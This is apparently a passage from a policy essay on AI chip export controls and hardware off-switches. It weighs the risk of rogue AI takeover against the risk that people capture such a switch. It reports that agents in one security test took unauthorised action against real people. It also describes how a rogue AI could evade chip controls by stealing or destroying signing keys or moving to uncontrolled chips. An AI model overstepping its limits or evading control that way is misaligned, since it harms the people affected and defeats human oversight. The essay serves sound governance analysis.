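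**Holders of smuggled chips** are the bill's main target. CSIS cites estimates that more than 1 million of Nvidia's deliberately weakened chips have reached China through grey markets since late 2022. When a tracked chip stops responding to location checks, officials learn that it may be missing and can block further sales to its buyer, but the chip keeps working. Each reported loss will therefore strengthen the case for Foster's licences, so a tracking system that finds a lot of smuggling could lead to an off-switch.

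**Owners of older chips** would also avoid the controls for a while. The June version applies when a company exports a chip, re-exports it or transfers it within a foreign country. A chip already in a Singapore data centre would remain outside the law as long as it stayed with the same user. These chips will matter less as new ones arrive.

**Customers who rent chips remotely** can pass every location check. A Chinese developer could train a model on chips in Malaysia that never leave their approved building. Nvidia says it is applying new Commerce Department rules on remote access worldwide, and the AI Overwatch Act also addresses the practice. *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) reports that the rules particularly concern Malaysia and Singapore. To enforce the rules, a cloud provider has to know who its customers really are, which it can't learn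 from a chip's location.

**Developers who need less computing power** are the hardest to bind for long. If better algorithms cut the work needed to train a model to a tenth, 100 chips could train it in the time that 1,000 take now. A group with 100 old chips and no contact with Nvidia could then train a model that had recently required a small data centre. This spreads the ability to build a given model but may not spread power, because a company with a million chips can use the same algorithms to build a stronger one.

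The early controls would therefore mostly bind law-abiding foreign companies that buy new American chips and have no good alternative, which are also the companies least likely to threaten anyone.

### Whether distrust of American chips spreads power

Some buyers may look for other suppliers rather than accept tracking or licences. ActuIA regards such controls as an obstacle to technological sovereignty and doubts that every country would accept American chips that have them. Chinese officials discouraged companies from using Nvidia's H20 in 2025 over a suspected switch that nobody had publicly proved to exist.

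It is hard to tell how much business this suspicion has cost. Faisal reports that Nvidia has told investors to expect no revenue from China, although it sold $2.4 billion worth of less advanced chips there in its latest quarter. But Washington has restricted Nvidia's sales and Beijing has discouraged purchases, so the figures don't show what Chinese buyers would do if neither government intervened. A better test would be a country that can buy American chips freely but chooses others because of the controls. There is no clear example in the public record yet.

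A buyer that wanted to avoid American controls would gain little by switching from Nvidia to another American company, because the Chip Security Act covers a class of chips regardless of who designs them. The buyer would probably have to turn to China, which has few chips to spare.

Even a modest second supply of AI chips could help a country that feared coercion. Suppose it runs 100,000 chips, of which 20,000 come from China and the rest need American licences. If Washington let the licences lapse, the country would keep a fifth of its computing power, perhaps enough for its hospitals and banks, so the threat of a cutoff would lose much of its force. The country would also depend partly on Beijing, but each supplier would have less power over it as long as the two remained rivals.

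This diversification spreads power among chip suppliers and gives their customers more bargaining power. It would also make a later agreement on AI harder to verify. Two blocs might manage to put a processor from each side in every enclosure. But if six countries made AI chips to avoid depending on either bloc, all six would have to agree to the controls, and any of them could offer chips without controls to customers who wanted to break the rules.

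Under the June version, the Commerce Department could waive the requirements if they placed an undue burden on American competitiveness and conflicted with national security, and if other export powers had not dealt with a large enough supply of uncontrolled foreign chips. American controls would then be most likely to end once buyers could get good chips elsewhere.

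## How misaligned or rogue AI changes the answer

Officials could use the tracking that Nvidia and Congress are introducing to find a missing chip, but not to stop an AI system running on it. Some supporters of stronger controls care most about being able to stop such a system, because they fear a rogue AI, one that has goals its developers did not intend and acts outside human control.

### AI takeover as concentrated power

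A rogue AI that took power from people would be the most extreme case of one actor gaining lasting, unchecked power. Human rulers die, and most need soldiers and officials who might desert them. Someone who seized a state with obedient AI would need fewer supporters but would still die. A rogue AI could copy itself and run indefinitely, and it might not need people at all. Anyone who wants to prevent concentrated power therefore has a reason to want a way to stop such a system, even one that carries some risk of abuse.

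*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit, makes this argument at length. If developers soon build AI far more capable than people, MIRI thinks loss of control is the default outcome and human extinction the likely result. It wants governments to build an "Off Switch", meaning the technical, legal and institutional means to stop dangerous AI worldwide, before they agree on whether to use it. MIRI would then have them use it for a halt that might last decades.

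The table shows how MIRI rates the risks in four possible futures. "Bad lock-in" means harmful conditions that become permanent, such as a stable worldwide dictatorship.

| Future | Loss of control | War | Bad lock-in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Off-switch, then a halt | Low | Low | Mid |
| US national project | High | High | High |
| Light regulation, much as today | High | Mid | Mid |
| Threats of sabotage | Mid | High | Mid |

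These are MIRI's judgements, and it gives no numbers to support them. MIRI rates the danger of lock-in no lower with an off-switch than with today's light regulation. It favours the off-switch because of the other risks, above all loss of control, so a reader who thinks loss of control is unlikely has much less reason to want one.

MIRI accepts that a government could abuse the switch for authoritarian ends. It argues that a treaty with the same obligations for every country would carry less of this risk than any other way of imposing a halt, and that it knows of no safe path to such powerful AI without some coordinated control. But MIRI's examples of a legitimate authority to operate the switch are the US government, the UN Security Council and a coalition of states. Its argument about shared obligations does not apply if the US government controls the switch alone.

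### What a halt requires, and how much of it depends on chips

*Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025) lists 35 measures that could contribute to a halt and grades each by technological readiness. "High" means that no technical obstacle remains, and "low" means that no working prototype exists or that important details are still undefined. The table gives the paper's grades for some of the main measures. The last column is a separate judgement about whether each measure needs a control inside the chip.

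| Measure | Readiness in 2025 | Needs a control in the chip? |
|---|---|---|
| Track shipments of chips | High | No |
| Inspect data centres | High | No |
| Monitor or restrict work at the data centre | High | Not necessarily |
| Shut down chip factories verifiably | High | No |
| Locate chips through their own hardware | Low | Yes |
| Monitor or restrict work through the chip | Low | Yes |
| Check that new chips contain agreed controls | Low | Yes |

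The grade for location is out of date now that Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence is in use, but the low grade for using the chip to restrict work is still more accurate. Governments could therefore begin a halt without chip-level controls if they knew where the chips were and the countries involved cooperated.

Barnett and colleagues describe one plan that would stop the production of new AI chips. Rival states could easily check that the factories had closed, and nobody would need access to anyone else's data centre. Existing chips would keep running, so the plan works best if governments act before the world has enough chips for dangerous AI.

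Another plan assumes that governments act only after serious harm. By then developers might already have trained dangerous models. In that case a limit on further training would come too late, and governments would have to restrict inference, the running of finished models. Hospitals, banks and ordinary customers depend on inference, so this version of the halt would need a much more powerful switch than a cap on training.

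Some of the other measures would give governments new power over people directly. Better algorithms let a developer do more with fewer chips, so Barnett and colleagues consider banning some lines of research, surveilling researchers' computers, and tracking where key researchers are and whom they work for. They acknowledge that such measures would significantly expand governments' authority, but argue that controlling dangerous AI after its release would take far more intrusive methods, if it were possible at all. That is a good reason to begin with chips and factories, but a weaker reason to track researchers, because a government could easily continue the tracking for other purposes.

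### Stopping an AI that has already spread

If governments did not prepare for a rogue AI, they would have to improvise. *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025), a RAND study, examines three options the United States might try alone and at short notice against a rogue AI that had spread around the world.

The first is to explode nuclear weapons in space, so that the electromagnetic pulse damages electronics on the ground. Each explosion would produce a strong pulse over only about 100,000 square kilometres, so covering a tenth of the world's land would take about 150 explosions. Buildings would shield many of the computers inside them, while the damage to power grids could cripple the human response. Other nuclear powers might also mistake the explosions for the start of a war.

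Shutting down the internet would be less violent but hardly more reliable. The system that translates website names into numerical addresses relies on 12 organisations, nine of them based in the United States. If the US government could make all 12 stop, most lookups would fail after about a day, but an AI could store the addresses and carry on. Physically cutting the network would mean disabling more than 1,000 exchange points and some 600 undersea cables, as well as satellites and private links.

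Vermeer's remaining option is to release specialised AI programs that would hunt the rogue system or use up the computing power it needs. Nobody has built such programs, and they might escape control themselves. He concludes that none of the three options is likely to be reliable, and that governments should focus on prevention and planning together in advance.

His study is good evidence against relying on a last-minute response. It doesn't show that a chip-level switch would work better, because he deliberately leaves out local measures such as cutting the power to a data centre. He expects these measures to be better wherever people can identify the target.

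Barnett and colleagues similarly argue that, in an emergency, an AI confined to known data centres would be fairly easy to shut down, but one that had spread to personal computers might be impossible to find, let alone stop. They think operating licences would make the most difference between these extremes, when the AI was using controlled chips in a place nobody had found or in a country that refused to help.

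The issuer would have to stop signing licences early enough to contain a rogue AI. If licences lasted 90 days and owners renewed them at different times, the average chip would still have 45 days left on its licence when the issuer decided to stop. One-day licences would cut the average to 12 hours. A switch meant for rogue AI therefore needs short licences. These also give the issuer more power over everyone else, since a country with a day to find replacement chips is worse off than one with three months.

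Short licences would also work poorly during an internet shutdown. If governments cut off the internet to contain an AI, licence renewals might not reach hospitals either. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* suggests licences that last for days, with satellite links or couriers as a backup.

Some loss-of-control incidents may be impossible to stop with any off switch. Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, separates cases where regaining control would be extremely costly from cases where it would be impossible. For the impossible cases, he recommends investing now in making society harder for an AI to attack.

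### Could the AI take over the switch?

A rogue AI that obtained the keys that sign licences could license the chips it was running on, which would leave people no better off than if they had never built a switch. It could also stop licensing the chips of anyone trying to resist it, which would leave people worse off than if they had no switch. If the AI ran on chips without controls, it could do this without a working key, by destroying every copy of the keys so that nobody could issue new licences.

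Recent tests suggest that designers should take the danger seriously. The UK AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes how two OpenAI models broke into the institute's hardest simulated company network without human help. The network had strong security and no deliberately planted way in. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that it finished, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time, according to Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168. The institute had spent five months building the network and, according to its chief executive, had expected it to hold out for much longer.

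The test made the attack easier in some ways. According to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026), OpenAI's cyber safeguards were off, no security team was watching, and a setup error gave the model a head start. A licensing authority would have guards and alarms. The models were also doing what the testers had asked, so their success is evidence of ability, not of a wish to rebel.

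But models have also gone beyond their instructions. The AI Security Institute disclosed in 2026 that agents in one of its routine tests had taken sustained, unauthorised action against real people and organisations. Martin (2026), in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*, reports that models from four companies reached real systems during security tests in the summer. He also reports that a British cyber security official warned that attackers can currently use AI more freely than defenders can, although nobody has yet seen a matching rise in attacks.

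In a licensing scheme, no server connected to the internet should hold a key that could stop a large share of the world's chips. By the time such a scheme exists, models will be better at breaking in than those the institute tested.

#### Keeping the keys offline

The obvious safeguard is to keep the signing key on a machine with no network connection, with staff carrying requests to it and signed licences away. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* also recommends keeping backups in several places, so that nobody can destroy every copy, and using different keys for different batches of chips, so that one theft exposes only some of the chips. Requiring several signers with different equipment would also help.

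How well this works depends on how many licences the key has to sign. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* assumes, in one calculation, a million chips, each with 1,000 security blocks that need two licences a day. That makes 2 billion signatures a day. At 64 bytes each, they would total 128 gigabytes, which a courier could carry on a single portable drive. But no person could check 2 billion requests, so the staff would have to trust the computer that compiled the list. If an attacker had altered the list, the staff would use the offline key to sign licences for the wrong chips along with the right ones.

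The key for an all-or-none scheme would be far easier to protect, because a few officials could read one short message a week and sign it by hand. But they couldn't single out the rogue AI's chips. Controls that target chips more precisely depend more on computers that an AI might attack.

Chip design can limit the damage from a successful attack. In the design by Petrie and colleagues, nobody could trigger the tamper response remotely, so an AI that captured the keys could lock chips but not make them self-destruct. People with a surviving backup key could then restart the chips. If the controls could only verify what chips were doing, an attacker could not use them to lock chips at all.

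### What chips cannot see or reach

A chip can't distinguish an attack on a network from a search for weaknesses to repair, so it wouldn't detect that an AI had gone rogue. A rogue AI that rented chips under a false name might look like any other paying customer, and it would keep receiving licences until somebody became suspicious. An off switch therefore depends on people and monitoring software to notice the problem.

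A rogue AI might also use chips without controls, and it wouldn't need many, because running a model takes far fewer chips than training one. If the AI moved to those chips before anyone acted, shutting down the controlled ones would mostly hurt its opponents.

Supporters can reply that the controls could stop the AI from getting that far. The encryption that Petrie and colleagues propose for sharing models between states could also contain a rogue AI, because a copy sent to a stolen or older chip would be unreadable. In *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (2025), Somani, Friedman and colleagues also urge governments to better protect model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model.

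This kind of containment concentrates less power than a general off-switch does, because a developer could lock its own models to its own chips without anyone gaining the ability to stop other developers' models. It wouldn't help with models that were already outside those chips, or with an AI that did harm through connections its developer had given it. Barnett and colleagues also rate the readiness of tying models to particular hardware as low. It still deserves more attention than it gets in arguments about off-switches, because it addresses part of the danger from rogue AI while giving people little additional power over others.

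### False alarms and emergencies that never end

Somebody would have to decide whether an emergency was real, probably with poor information. In RAND exercises, participants played the US president's senior security advisers during a worldwide cyberattack by rogue AI agents. RAND's *Infinite Potential* reports that a key need was working out who was behind the attack. In a real attack, officials might wrongly suspect a foreign government or a criminal gang, and an AI could try to encourage the mistake.

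False alarms could easily outnumber real ones. Suppose, using invented figures, that a rogue AI causes an emergency in 1 year out of 100, officials recognise 90 per cent of these emergencies, and a convincing false alarm occurs in 5 per cent of the other years. In 1,000 years there would be 9 real alarms and about 50 false ones, so about 85 per cent of alarms would be false.

That might be acceptable if each alarm stopped a limited set of chips for three days, but it would be much worse if an alarm began a halt of unknown length. MIRI would keep its halt in place until researchers had solved the technical problems of making powerful AI safe, and it says nobody yet knows what all of those problems are. Whoever judged whether they had been solved would also decide when the emergency ended. A government that enjoyed its new powers could keep finding more problems to solve, and honest officials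 might be afraid to restart AI in case they were wrong.

The usual legal remedy is an emergency power that lapses unless a legislature renews it. This remedy can fail when chips need operating licences, because after the power lapses the chips stay off until somebody signs new licences. An official could therefore prolong the shutdown by doing nothing. The time limit would be effective only if the chips had a fallback that didn't depend on the same official, such as a second issuer or a baseline ruleset that allowed ordinary work.

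MIRI's agenda distinguishes an immediate response to a rogue AI, a pause of months or years, and a moratorium that could last longer. These stages could have different safeguards. For example, a few officials might have the power to stop suspect chips for several days, but extending the shutdown would require publishing the evidence and getting the consent of rival states. This would make it harder to turn a false alarm into permanent control, but rivals might refuse a necessary extension.

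Leaving most existing services running during a halt would also help. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, propose to stop dangerous advances while people keep using today's safe AI applications. Like a baseline of approved models, this exemption would fail if a model already in wide use turned out to be dangerous.

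### Comparing the two risks

A simple illustration shows when a switch would lower the total risk that some actor, human or AI, takes lasting, unchecked power. It has three quantities:

- *r* is the chance of an AI takeover without a switch.
- *s* is the share of that risk that the switch removes.
- *q* is the chance that people capture the switch and gain lasting, unchecked power that they would not have had otherwise.

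If the two disasters can't both happen, the total risk is *r* without the switch and *r* × (1 − *s*) + *q* with it. The switch therefore lowers the total when *r* × *s* is greater than *q*.

Suppose *r* is 0.10 and *s* is 0.3. The switch then removes 0.03 of risk. The total falls from 0.10 to 0.09 if *q* is 0.02, but rises to 0.12 if *q* is 0.05. These figures are illustrations, not estimates. The table gives the break-even value of *q* for other values of *r* and *s*.

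| Chance of AI takeover, *r* | *s* = 0.1 | *s* = 0.3 | *s* = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.001 | 0.003 | 0.006 |
| 0.10 | 0.010 | 0.030 | 0.060 |
| 0.50 | 0.050 | 0.150 | 0.300 |

The value of *s* has to account for attacks on the switch itself. If the switch lowered risk by 0.04 by preventing some takeovers but raised it by 0.01 by helping an AI succeed in others, the net reduction would be 0.03. An easily captured switch could have a negative *s* and would then raise total risk even if no person ever abused it.

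#### A better test than break-even

A switch can pass this test and still be a worse choice than simpler measures. Suppose that inspectors and circuit breakers in data centres would remove 20 per cent of the AI risk and add 0.005 of human risk. With *r* at 0.10, the net gain would be 0.015. Operating licences that removed 30 per cent of the AI risk but added 0.02 of human risk would bring a net gain of 0.01. Supporters of a chip-level switch therefore have to show how much it adds to what governments could do without one.

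The risk also grows with time, because people could capture the switch in any year it exists. An annual chance of 0.1 per cent adds up to about 3 per cent over 30 years, which would cancel the whole benefit in the main example. For a halt of several decades to be worthwhile, that annual chance would have to be extremely low. The halt would also have to last long enough for researchers to make AI safe, or it might only delay an AI takeover.

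#### When one outcome is worse than the other

The comparison so far counts an AI takeover and a human dictatorship as equally bad. If an AI takeover is *w* times as bad as a dictatorship, the switch helps when *w* × *r* × *s* is greater than *q*. Someone who expects an AI takeover to end in extinction might set *w* at 2. The product is then 0.06, so the switch helps even when *q* is 0.05. With *w* at 0.5, which someone might choose if they think a permanent dictatorship would be worse than extinction, the product is 0.015 and the switch does harm even when *q* is 0.02.

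The chance of later removing a regime that captured a switch has a similar effect. If people eventually overthrew half of these regimes, a *q* of 0.05 would leave only 0.025 of lasting risk, which is less than the 0.03 that the switch removes. The harm done before then would still matter. Many past dictatorships have fallen, but a ruler who kept obedient AI while denying it to everyone else would be harder to overthrow than any past dictator, so the historical record may be too encouraging. Nobody could reverse human extinction, although an AI takeover would not necessarily cause it.

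#### Why agreement on the hardware isn't enough

Two engineers might agree that *s* is 0.3 and *q* is 0.02 for a given chip, yet disagree about whether it should have the switch. If one puts the chance of an AI takeover at 50 per cent, the switch removes 0.15 of risk and she will strongly favour it. If the other puts that chance at 1 per cent, the switch removes 0.003 and he will think it reckless. A better enclosure or a safer key wouldn't settle their disagreement unless it brought *q* below 0.003. They might also disagree about *w*, which is a moral question that hardware tests can't settle.

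People's views may also depend on where they live. Someone in a country that holds a key faces the same rogue AI as someone in a country that only buys chips, but may reasonably expect a lower chance that a captured switch will be used against them.

New evidence about AI won't necessarily bring supporters and critics of the controls closer to agreement. The break-ins at the AI Security Institute are a reason to raise *r*, since a system that can get into secure networks is more dangerous if it escapes. They are also a reason to lower *s*, because the same system could attack the switch, and to raise *q*, because people could use such models to steal the keys. A supporter and a critic could both interpret the results correctly and each become more confident in their original view.
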